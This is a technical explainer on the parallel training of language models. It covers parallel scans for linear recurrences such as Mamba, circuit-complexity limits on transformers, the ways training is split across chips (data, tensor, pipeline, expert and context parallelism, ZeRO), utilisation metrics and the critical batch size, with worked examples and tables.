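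### Recurrence as a parallel scan

The memory equation of the LSTM is close to one that chips can parallelise. It multiplies the old memory by one number and adds another. The obstacle is that both numbers depend on the network's previous output. If the network calculated them from the current token alone, it would know all of them in advance, and the update would be a linear recurrence:

hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

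Suppose four tokens each have a = 0.5, their b values are 8, 4, 2 and 6, and the memory starts at zero. Processing the tokens in order sets the memory to 8, then 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8, then 6, then 9.

A parallel scan gets the same answers by combining updates before computing the memory they apply to. For example, "halve and add 4" followed by "halve and add 2" is equivalent to the single update "quarter and add 4". In round one, the scan combines each token's update with that of its neighbour on the left. In round two, it combines each result with the result two places to the left.

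| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (b) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 8 | 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8 | 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 + 6 = 7 |
| After round 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.25 × 8 + 4 = 6 | 0.25 × 8 + 7 = 9 |

All the calculations within a round can run at the same time. The distance doubles each round, so 1,000 tokens need ten rounds instead of 1,000 steps. This simple version does more arithmetic, about 9,000 combinations instead of 999, though more efficient versions exist.

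This method works because combining two linear updates gives another linear update, which takes only two numbers to describe. An LSTM calculates its gates by passing its previous output through nonlinear functions, so combining 500 of its updates gives a formula about as long as the original 500 steps.

### Mamba and linear attention

Mamba, a state space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is the best-known language model built on a linear recurrence. Each token determines how much of the memory to keep and what to add, but the model updates the old memory only by multiplying it and adding to it.

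Efficient scanning also requires limiting how each update mixes the numbers in the memory. If an update could mix all d numbers, combining two updates would mean multiplying two d × d grids, which takes about d³ operations. Mamba lets each number evolve separately, so combining two updates takes only about d operations. Researchers changed the mathematics of recurrence to fit parallel chips. *ParaRNN*, a 2025 Apple paper by Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, describes the linear form as "dictated by necessity rather than choice".

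Linear attention starts from the transformer and reaches a similar design. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), so the network doesn't have to build a grid of scores for every pair of tokens. It can instead keep a running total, adding the product of each token's key and value to a fixed-size grid. Gated DeltaNet, a recent variant, also lets old content fade and corrects what the grid already holds for a key before writing a new value.

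The grid's fixed size limits how much it can store exactly. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the grid holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. When a model has to look up one name in a long document, the grid may no longer hold that name clearly.

Many developers therefore combine the two kinds of layer. *FG²-GDN* (2026) uses three recurrent linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, a layout it takes from Kimi Linear, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The full-attention layers in *FG²-GDN* receive no direct information about word order, which the model gets entirely from the recurrent layers. IBM's Granite 4.0, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and AI21's Jamba are also hybrids, with Mamba layers.

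*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) measured the time per training iteration on sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A hybrid with full attention in a third of its layers took less than half as long as a standard transformer:

| Layers | Seconds per iteration | Increase in time as sequences got longer |
|---|---|---|
| All softmax attention | 3.37 | 192% |
| One-third softmax, rest Gated DeltaNet | 1.56 | 65% |
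| All Gated DeltaNet | 0.96 | 8% |

The purely linear version was fastest, but hybrids often recovered prediction accuracy that it lost. Linear layers may also need careful tuning. In a hybrid with 3 billion parameters, the final error was 1.955 at learning rates (which scale each weight update) of 0.00015 and 0.0003, but 2.332 at 0.0005.

The recurrent layers in these hybrids save time, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that they also help construct the query, which specifies what to look up, while the softmax layers do the lookup. The same pattern appeared with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba.

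### Parallelising a nonlinear recurrence

Danieli and colleagues went further and trained nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel. They used Newton's method, treating the memory after each token as an unknown and solving for all the unknowns together. The method starts with a guess for every position, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation near each guess, and solves the resulting linear recurrence with a scan. The solution becomes the next guess, and the steps repeat.

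For example, take the recurrence hₜ = 1 + hₜ₋₁²/4, starting from zero. The first three values are 1, 1.25 and about 1.391. Suppose we initially guess 1 for all three. Near h = 1, the curve 1 + h²/4 is close to the line 0.75 + 0.5h. Solving with that line gives 1, 1.25 and 1.375. A second round, with a new line at each of these values, gives the exact answer. Three steps are too few for the method to save time, but it does on longer sequences if the number of rounds stays small.

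Three rounds were always enough in the networks that Danieli and colleagues tested. Their program ran up to 665 times faster than applying the same recurrence one token at a time. It used simplified versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a related network with fewer gates. As in Mamba, each part of the memory updates independently, and later layers mix the parts. On sequences of 512 tokens, the fastest version of the GRU ran 2.6 times as fast as Mamba's recurrence, and the LSTM ran 1.5 times as fast.

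The timings also show how the hardware limits a scan. Up to about 2,000 tokens, the optimised version spent most of its time reading memory, so its running time barely increased with sequence length. In a plainer version, time grew with the logarithm of the length until about 260,000 tokens. Beyond that, the GPU had no spare capacity, and time grew in proportion to length.

The team then trained models with about 7 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a short passage. The parity test, which used separate one-layer models, measures whether a model can tell if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, so guessing gets 50%.

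| Model | Perplexity | HellaSwag, 10 examples given (%) | Parity, one layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 69.8 | 51 |
| Parallel LSTM | 9.16 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Parallel GRU | 9.19 | 65.9 | 100 |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 63.0 | 53 |

The recurrent networks did about as well as the transformer, and they generated about 35 to 37 tokens per second, against 27 for Mamba. This supports the view that transformers displaced LSTMs partly because LSTMs were hard to train in parallel, and not just because of the quality of their predictions. It is weaker evidence that recurrent networks are better than transformers, because the recurrent models included extra components from Mamba that the transformer lacked. The models were also trained on little data for their size by current standards, around 20 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 200 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

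Mamba-2 fails on parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Danieli and colleagues attribute this to its linear recurrence, but linearity alone can't be the reason, because a linear recurrence could track parity by multiplying its memory by −1 at every one and by 1 at every zero. Mamba can't flip the sign because its multipliers are always positive. Parity also doesn't need many ordered steps, since a parallel machine can count all the ones together and check the total.

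### The parallelism tradeoff

Some problems may have no such shortcut. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) studied what a transformer can calculate in a single pass by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that operate on bits. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. With enough processors, depth determines how long the calculation takes.

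A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and checks whether the count reaches a set level. A circuit of these gates can provably do whatever a transformer does, with a depth that stays constant however long the input is. The number of gates grows polynomially with the input length, for example as its square or cube. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is generous compared with the fixed 16 or 32 bits of real chips.

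A transformer with 100 layers applies 100 layers whether a text has 1,000 tokens or a million, while an LSTM updates its memory once per token, so the longer text requires a million updates.

Most complexity theorists believe that constant-depth circuits of this kind cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. If they are right, no such transformer can solve certain problems exactly for inputs of every length, including systems of linear equations and checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff. They also suggested that these limits might help learning by narrowing what a network can learn, but had no evidence for this.

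The result applies only to inputs above some unspecified length, so a large transformer might still solve every case that anyone needs. It also applies only to exact solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that the limits matter in practice. They call a problem inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuit can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. They hypothesize that many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and simulating physical systems, are inherently serial, so adding parallel compute alone will not be enough.

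One of their examples is Rule 110, a process that updates a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1, in which case it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, with zeros on both sides, the rows are:

```
0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1 1
0 1 1 0 1
1 1 1 1 1
```

In Rule 110, a computer can update all the cells in a row at the same time, but each row depends on the one above. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if the starting row encodes the right program. A fast parallel method for finding the value of a given cell many rows down would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

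Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Liu and colleagues state that impossibility as an assumption, and a proof may be far off. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, an October 2026 paper on circuit complexity, notes that researchers have yet to find even one explicit function that provably needs more than a linear number of gates in a circuit of logarithmic depth.

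Liu and colleagues also overstate the case when they write that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating each step without shortcuts. Their definition would count a problem as inherently serial even if a parallel machine could do a million steps of work in 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that the label describes the hardest cases, and that parallel methods may handle most cases in practice.

Neither Mamba nor Newton's method avoids the limit. According to earlier proofs that Liu and colleagues cite, linear state space models of fixed depth belong to the same class of shallow circuits as transformers. As for Newton's method, if three rounds of scanning solve a recurrence at any length, then the recurrence is not inherently serial by Liu and colleagues' definition. For an inherently serial recurrence, the number of rounds would have to grow with the length of the text, and the only general guarantee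 is that the method finishes within as many rounds as there are tokens. If it needed that many, it would be slower than processing the text in order.

Transformers can recover serial depth through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, because each new token can build on results already in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Such a model could write out Rule 110 row by row, using the previous row to work out each new cell. Liu and colleagues agree that chain-of-thought is among the methods that can solve serial problems, and they count it as evidence for the hypothesis because the improvement comes from adding steps in sequence.

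Writing everything out can be an inefficient way to get those steps. Starting from a single 1, the pattern grows by at most one cell per row, so 1,000 rows contain about 500,000 cells. At one token per cell, the model would need about 500,000 sequential passes, while a machine that updated whole rows at once would need only about 1,000 steps. More chips can run many such problems side by side, but they do much less to speed up any one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend investing in processors that finish each step sooner, as well as in more parallel ones.

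## How is one training run divided among thousands of chips?

The updates in a training run must happen in order, but engineers can divide the work between one update and the next. They can give each chip some of the tokens or some of the weights in a layer's multiplication. They can also give chips separate multiplications, such as those of different layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, 2024) argue that these are the only options, because a single matrix multiplication divides only along its tokens or its width.

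| Method | What each chip gets | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Gradients, once per update |
| Sequence or context parallelism | Part of each text | Keys and values, in every attention layer |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer's weights | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of layers | Activations, at the boundary between groups |
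| Expert parallelism | Some of a layer's sub-networks | Tokens, on their way to and from those sub-networks |

Large runs combine several ways of splitting the work, and the number of chips is the product of the number of parts in each split. For example, splitting every layer 8 ways, the stack of layers 16 ways and the batch 128 ways uses 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips.

### Data parallelism and all-reduce

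In the simplest form of data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then sum their gradients using an operation called an all-reduce, in which each chip starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. Every copy therefore gets the same update, and the copies stay identical.

Suppose four chips each have a gradient of 4 million numbers. Each chip sums one quarter of the list. In the first half of the operation, the reduce-scatter, a chip receives the other three chips' values for its quarter and adds them to its own. In the second half, the all-gather, it receives the three quarters that the others have finished. A chip receives 3 million numbers in each half, or 6 million in all, which is 1.5 times the length of the gradient. With N chips the factor is 2(N − 1)/N, which approaches 2 as N grows.

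Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that, with ordinary messages between chips, giving all N chips the sum of any one number in the gradient takes at least 2(N − 1) messages. N − 1 messages have to pass before any chip can know the full sum, and each of the other N − 1 chips must then receive at least one more. Switches that do the addition inside the network can roughly halve the traffic.

Each model copy therefore exchanges about 2 × parameters numbers per update. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number:

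2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 2 bytes = 280 GB

The GPUs that trained Llama 3 had network links of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The exchange takes 5.6 seconds over one such link. If the copy is spread over 64 chips, each with its own link, each chip exchanges only its 1/64 share, and the time falls to about 0.09 seconds.

Whether that is fast enough depends on how long the arithmetic takes. With 128 such copies, the cluster has 8,192 chips. If they are H100s at 40% utilisation, they process a batch of 16 million tokens in about two seconds. An exchange of 5.6 seconds would leave them idle most of the time, while one of 0.09 seconds adds at most about 4% to the time per batch. The chips can avoid much of that delay, because the backward pass finishes the last layers first, and they can send those gradients while they work on earlier layers.

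Data parallelism alone is limited by memory and batch size. Each chip has to hold a whole model, which may not fit in its memory. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, point out that a batch of 1,000 texts can occupy at most 1,000 copies of the model, and that chips become inefficient before then because each has too little to process. A larger batch helps only up to the critical batch size, beyond which more data per update brings sharply diminishing gains in speed.

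### Sharding the optimiser state and the weights

A model takes up much more memory during training than afterwards. A common recipe needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser state. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates, and its state is a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 GB, the memory of 14 H100s, not counting activations.

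In plain data parallelism, every copy of the model stores the same optimiser state. ZeRO, a method Rajbhandari and colleagues published in 2020, removes this duplication by updating the weights between the two steps of the all-reduce. After the first step, the reduce-scatter, each chip has the complete gradient for its own share of the weights. It updates that share, and the all-gather then distributes the new weights instead of the summed gradients. With N chips, each needs only 1/N of the optimiser state, and the traffic doesn't increase.

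The most thorough version, ZeRO-3 or fully sharded data parallelism, splits the weights as well. Each chip collects a layer's weights from the other chips just before using them and discards them afterwards, in both the forward and backward passes. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic at 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. This traffic also recurs for every microbatch, the portion of the batch a chip processes at one time. However, a layer's weights don't depend on the previous layer's output, so a chip can request them early and keep calculating while they arrive.

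This works only if each chip has enough calculation to do while it waits. Narayanan and colleagues compared ZeRO-3 with a combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism on a 175-billion-parameter model. They kept the batch at 1,536 sequences as they added GPUs. The table gives the speed per GPU and the estimated time to train on 300 billion tokens.

| GPUs | ZeRO-3, trillion FLOP/s | ZeRO-3, days | Tensor and pipeline, trillion FLOP/s | Tensor and pipeline, days |
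|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 90 | 153 | 84 |
| 768 | 88 | 74 | 149 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 74 | 141 | 23 |

With ZeRO-3, the second doubling of the cluster saved no time. Each GPU fetched the same weights as before but used them to process only one sequence instead of two. Narayanan and colleagues note that adding tensor parallelism to ZeRO-3 might have improved its results.

### Tensor parallelism

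Tensor parallelism divides the multiplication inside a layer. In the earlier example, the layer multiplies tokens (1, 2) and (3, 4) by weights with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). If one chip holds the left column of weights, 5 and 7, it can calculate the left column of the output, 19 and 43, on its own. A second chip does the same with the right column. If each chip holds a row of weights instead, it can calculate only part of every output entry. For the top-left entry, one chip has 1 × 5 = 5 and the other has 2 × 7 = 14, and they must add these to get 19.

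NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software uses both cuts in turn. Part of each transformer layer is two multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. Megatron-LM splits the first grid of weights by columns and the second by rows, so each chip's output from the first multiplication is the input it needs for the second, and the chips communicate only once, at the end. The order matters because the nonlinear function must be applied to complete sums, and splitting the first grid by rows would leave each chip with only a partial sum. Suppose two chips hold the partial sums 3 and −5. Applying a ReLU to the total, −2, gives 0, but applying it to each part and then adding gives 3. The attention part of the layer is split by heads, which are smaller attention calculations that run side by side. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

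Splitting each layer across chips makes them exchange a lot of data. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, and it represents each token as a row of 16,384 numbers. By Narayanan and colleagues' formula, if the model is split over eight chips, each chip sends about 1.9 GB per layer for a single text of 8,192 tokens. That takes about 4 milliseconds over NVLink, at 450 GB/s in each direction, but would take 38 milliseconds over a 50 GB/s network link. The layer's arithmetic takes about 20 milliseconds at an H100's peak speed. The chips can't easily do other work while they wait, because the next calculation needs the data being sent.

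Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips that share fast links, which until recently meant the eight GPUs of one server. Narayanan and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server, then adding pipeline parallelism to spread the model across more servers. In their tests, poor combinations of the two ran at as little as half the speed of good ones. Splitting tensors more finely also gives each chip smaller matrix multiplications, which use its arithmetic circuits less efficiently.

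### Pipeline parallelism and idle time

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, a different set of layers. The chips exchange much less data because they only send the activations at each boundary between sets. In the Llama 3 example, that is about 0.27 GB per text in each direction, a seventh of what tensor parallelism sends for one layer. The drawback is that the second chip can't start until the first has finished.

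Splitting the batch into microbatches reduces the wait. Here four chips process microbatches A to D in the forward pass, and a dot marks an idle step:

```
step      1   2   3   4   5   6   7
chip 1    A   B   C   D   .   .   .
chip 2    .   A   B   C   D   .   .
chip 3    .   .   A   B   C   D   .
chip 4    .   .   .   A   B   C   D
```

Each chip works for four steps and waits for three. The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. With p stages and m microbatches:

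idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) / m

idle time ÷ total time = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Narayanan and colleagues use the first formula, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the second. The pipeline above has an idle share of 75% by the first and 43% by the second. Without microbatches, the chips would be idle for three quarters of the total time.

With more microbatches, chips spend less time waiting. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that utilisation differed by a factor of up to 3.1 between layouts of the same mixture-of-experts models, and that the number of microbatches per pipeline stage explains almost all of the difference. Speed dropped sharply as that number fell towards one, and stopped improving once it reached about four. But a fixed batch can be split into only a limited number of microbatches, and very small ones make each multiplication inefficient.

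The schedule also affects memory use and idle time. GPipe, the Google system from 2019 that popularised microbatches, runs all the forward passes before any backward pass, so each chip must store activations for every microbatch. A later schedule alternates between forward and backward passes and stores activations for at most p microbatches. Its idle time is the same, but interleaving can reduce it by giving each chip several separate pieces of the model, such as layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. With v pieces per chip, idle time falls by a factor of v and communication rises by the same factor.

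A 2024 schedule by Qi and colleagues can eliminate the idle time, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. In the backward pass, the previous stage needs only the gradients of the activations, so a chip can send those first and calculate the gradients of its own weights when it would otherwise be idle. This schedule needs about twice as much memory for activations as interleaving and at least 2p − 1 microbatches.

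All these formulas assume that every stage takes equally long, which is hard to achieve. A pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage, and the last stage has extra work because it turns the model's output into predictions. To balance the stages, Meta gave the first and last stages of Llama 3 one layer fewer than the others.

### Mixture of experts and expert parallelism

In a standard transformer, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture of experts replaces the largest weight grids in a layer with many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters and 256 experts but uses only 23.4 billion parameters for each token (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it takes less than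 a twentieth of the compute that a standard model of the same size would need.

Using only some of the experts for each token saves arithmetic, but it makes the model harder to divide among chips. In a standard model, adding weights also adds arithmetic, which chips can do while data moves between them, hiding some of the communication time. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that in a mixture of experts, memory grows with the total number of experts, while arithmetic grows only with the number that each token uses.

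Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. Each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, which return the results. Engineers call this exchange an all-to-all because any chip may send tokens to any other. A token that uses ten experts goes to at most ten chips, however large the group is, so the traffic per chip levels off as the group grows. With tensor parallelism, the traffic per chip keeps rising if the number of tokens per chip stays the same. Fan and colleagues therefore spread experts over 64 GPUs without using tensor parallelism.

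The exchange still needs fast links. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* covers models of up to 18 billion parameters on servers with eight GPUs. It found that expert parallelism helped within a server but hurt when spread across servers. In a test described in *Piper* (2026), a model grew from 16 to 256 experts as the cluster grew from 64 to 1,024 GPUs. The larger cluster kept 73% of the smaller one's efficiency, and adding pipeline parallelism was critical to limiting the delay from all-to-all exchanges.

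Uneven routing is another problem. If the router sends too many tokens to the same expert, the chip that holds it falls behind, and the other chips must wait. Many speed tests avoid this by forcing the router to spread tokens evenly, so they may overstate the speed of real training.

### Splitting a long text

A single text can also be too long for one chip. Splitting it among chips is easy except in attention, where each token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In context parallelism, the chips exchange these keys and values in every attention layer. In Megatron-LM, "sequence parallelism" means a narrower technique that, between the steps of tensor parallelism, splits the activations by token to save memory.

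To train Llama 3, Meta cut each text into twice as many chunks as there were chips sharing it, and gave each chip an early chunk and a late one. With two chips and four chunks, the first chip takes chunks 1 and 4, and the second takes 2 and 3. This balances the work better than giving each chip one consecutive piece of equal length, because later tokens attend to more text. Each chip collected all the keys and values before calculating attention for its own tokens. The transfer was small because Llama 3 has only 8 sets of keys and values for its 128 attention heads.

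On 512 GPUs, with 4 million tokens per update, Fan and colleagues lengthened the texts from about 8,000 tokens to a million and split each one over 128 GPUs. The time per update rose from 5.1 to 35.8 seconds. Most of the increase came from extra attention work, which grew from 3% to 64% of GPU activity, but useful arithmetic per second also fell by 30%. At a million tokens, the GPUs exchanged keys and values over the slower network, and almost none of this exchange overlapped with calculation. Models with very long contexts need several methods together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, describes using a two-stage form of context parallelism with expert parallelism and ZeRO.

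### From DistBelief to Llama 3

Google's DistBelief, the software behind the 2012 network that trained on 16,000 CPU cores, already split one network across many machines and trained several copies at once. Each copy sent its gradients to central servers without waiting for the others, so it might have calculated them with weights that other copies had since changed. This kept the machines busy but made the updates less exact and the results hard to reproduce. GPipe kept the updates exact by making all the chips wait at the end of each batch. With four chips and eight microbatches, its schedule keeps them busy at most 73% of the time.

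The systems that followed combined more and more methods:

| System | Chips | Parameters | Layout | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 512 V100s | 8.3 billion | 8 tensor × 64 data | about 23% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 1 trillion | 8 tensor × 64 pipeline × 6 data | 52% |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 8,192 H100s | 405 billion | 8 tensor × 16 pipeline × 64 data | 43% |
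| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 405 billion | 8 tensor × 16 pipeline × 128 data | 41% |
| Llama 3, long texts | 16,384 H100s | 405 billion | 8 tensor × 16 context × 16 pipeline × 8 data | 38% |

The first figure combines two results in *Megatron-LM* (2019). A single GPU running alone reached 30% of its peak speed, and when 512 GPUs ran together, each reached 76% of that single-GPU speed.

Reported utilisation fell from 52% in 2021 to 41% in 2024, mostly because the counting method changed. To save memory, Narayanan and colleagues discarded most activations and recomputed them with a second forward pass. They counted this repeated work, which gives 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. Without it, their 52% becomes about 39%. Utilisation therefore stayed at about 40% between 2021 and 2024, while the number of chips rose fivefold and each chip's peak speed tripled. The 2021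 result measured only speed; the team estimated that full training would take 84 days.

Llama 3's training became slightly less efficient when Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributes this to keeping the batch at 16 million tokens, which reduced the number of sequences per model copy from 32 to 16. The pipeline formula supports this explanation. Meta's description of the stages implies that each chip held eight separate pieces of the model, each one layer long. If each microbatch was one sequence, idle time was 15/(8 × 32), or 6% of working time, on the smaller cluster and 15/(8 × 16), or 12%, on the larger one. That alone would have reduced the speed per GPU from 430 trillion FLOP/s to about 408, and Meta measured 400. Without interleaving, the larger cluster's idle time would have been 94% of its working time.

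Chips also lose less time to communication if they keep calculating while they exchange data. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes training on up to 12,288 GPUs, reports that this overlap raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points in a test on 256 GPUs.

### Interruptions

When chips work in lockstep, a single failure can force the whole job to restart. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected ones (35%), and failures of GPU memory and other GPU parts bring the total to 268 (64%). The individual chips were still fairly reliable, since 268 failures across 16,384 GPUs is one failure per GPU every nine years. With the same rate of unexpected interruptions per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half an hour.

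Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because the system saved the model's state often and restarted mostly by itself. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Chips that were slow but still running were harder to find, and a single one could slow down thousands of others. Training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

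### Large runs in 2025 and 2026

Newer hardware has changed which methods work best. NVIDIA's GB300 systems connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, up from 8, and each GPU has about 298 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100. Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA used the larger NVLink groups and extra memory to drop the pipeline. They split the weights outside the experts over 64 GPUs in one NVLink group, as ZeRO-3 does, and fetch each grid of weights shortly before the multiplication that needs it. The experts hold most of the model's parameters, and the team also splits their weights across several NVLink groups. These weights take longer to arrive because they cross the slower network, so each GPU requests them a full mixture-of-experts block ahead.

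On a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 256 to 1,024 GPUs, the new method was 27–31% faster than a tuned combination with pipeline parallelism. In 2021 the pipeline had been much faster. The pipeline's main weakness in the new test was imbalance between its stages. The last stage took 20% longer than average, and the first spent 29% of its time on transfers and waiting, compared with 4.5% for an ideal pipeline. But the new method used 29–48% more memory, and its speed advantage fell from 26% to 16% when the batch grew eightfold, which gave the pipeline more microbatches.

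Fan and colleagues also ran a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300s. It reached 13.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 1,060 trillion per GPU, and each GPU ran at 98% of its speed in a cluster of 4,096. The batch grew with the cluster in that comparison, reaching about 100 million tokens, six times Llama 3's. When the batch size was fixed and the cluster doubled from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs, each GPU kept 92% of its speed. These results measure only speed, so they don't show whether a model learns well from such large batches.

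Results are less consistent for models that developers went on to train. Reflection reports that Beam's pretraining reached 21% utilisation in steady running and averaged 18%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Solar Open, a mixture of experts with 102 billion parameters. When its developers went from 16 to 60 servers with NVIDIA B200s, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, evidently per GPU. They recovered the speed by splitting the weights within smaller groups of GPUs, so that fewer transfers crossed the whole cluster.

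Large clusters can use chips other than NVIDIA's. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, trained a model of 220 billion parameters on Intel GPUs in the Aurora supercomputer. Efficiency stayed at around 90% when they went from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (Intel divides its GPUs into tiles). That figure is relative to a smaller version of the same system, so it could be high even if every tile ran far below its peak speed.

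### Why utilisation figures are hard to compare

Utilisation is a fraction, and researchers disagree about how to calculate both the numerator and the denominator. The numerator is the useful arithmetic. Narayanan and colleagues included repeated forward passes in it, while Meta and Reflection left them out. For PaLM, a Google model trained on 6,144 TPUs, *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives a utilisation of 57.8% with repeated work and 46.2% without. Researchers also have to decide how much of the attention arithmetic to count, because a language model uses only about half the grid of attention scores. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of Huawei's Ascend chips, counts only that half. Counting the full grid would make the same run look more efficient.

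Utilisation is measured against the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Fan and colleagues' run used mostly 8-bit numbers and reached 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. That is 47% of the 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion that Reflection uses for the B300, the GPU in the GB300 system, but 24% of an 8-bit peak twice as high. Beam's 18–21% also uses the 16-bit peak, but comparing it with the 47% is not a fair test of how well Reflection and NVIDIA used their chips. Fan and colleagues' model does over five times as much arithmetic per token, which makes it easier to overlap communication with computation, and they measured a short test instead of a whole training run.

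The problem is greater with 4-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports reaching 86.3% of the 16-bit peak while training a model of 8 billion parameters with one 4-bit method. A faster program could exceed 100% by this measure, because the chip performs 4-bit arithmetic several times as fast as 16-bit. Tokens per second on the same model and chips are easier to interpret. The 4-bit method processed 37,200 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 18,800 for 16-bit training. Even this doesn't settle which was better, because the 4-bit model finished with a training error 2.11% higher.

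## How many chips can one training run use before the extra ones are wasted?

Every update starts from the weights that the previous update produced, so chips must calculate updates one after another, however many chips there are. Extra chips can either process a larger batch, so the run needs fewer updates, or split the same batch more finely, so each update takes less time. Enlarging the batch eventually stops improving the updates, and if the work is split too finely, moving data between chips takes longer than the calculations. On the biggest clusters, hardware failures can cancel much of the gain before a run reaches either limit.

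### Gradient noise

A batch is a sample of the training data, so its average gradient is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Suppose the true gradient for some weight is 1, but the gradients from single examples have a standard deviation of 10. An update based on one example is almost pure noise. Averaging 100 examples cuts the standard deviation to 1, the same size as the true gradient, and averaging 10,000 cuts it to 0.1. Doubling the batch beyond that doubles the arithmetic but hardly changes the update.

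McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, gave the name "gradient noise scale" to the batch size at which signal and noise balance. In its simplest form it is the variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For the single weight above, that is 100/1 = 100. A noisy gradient also calls for a smaller step, because a large step in a wrong direction can raise the error. Treating the error near the current weights as a quadratic curve, they derived how much progress the best possible step makes:

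progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

In the example, a batch of 1 makes about 1% of the maximum progress, a batch of 100 makes half of it, and a batch of 10,000 makes 99%. Averaging this over a whole run gives a relation between the number of updates S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given level of performance:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates the run would need with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with tiny ones. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. Since E is the batch size times S, the batch size fixes both quantities:

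| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Updates ÷ minimum | Examples ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 |

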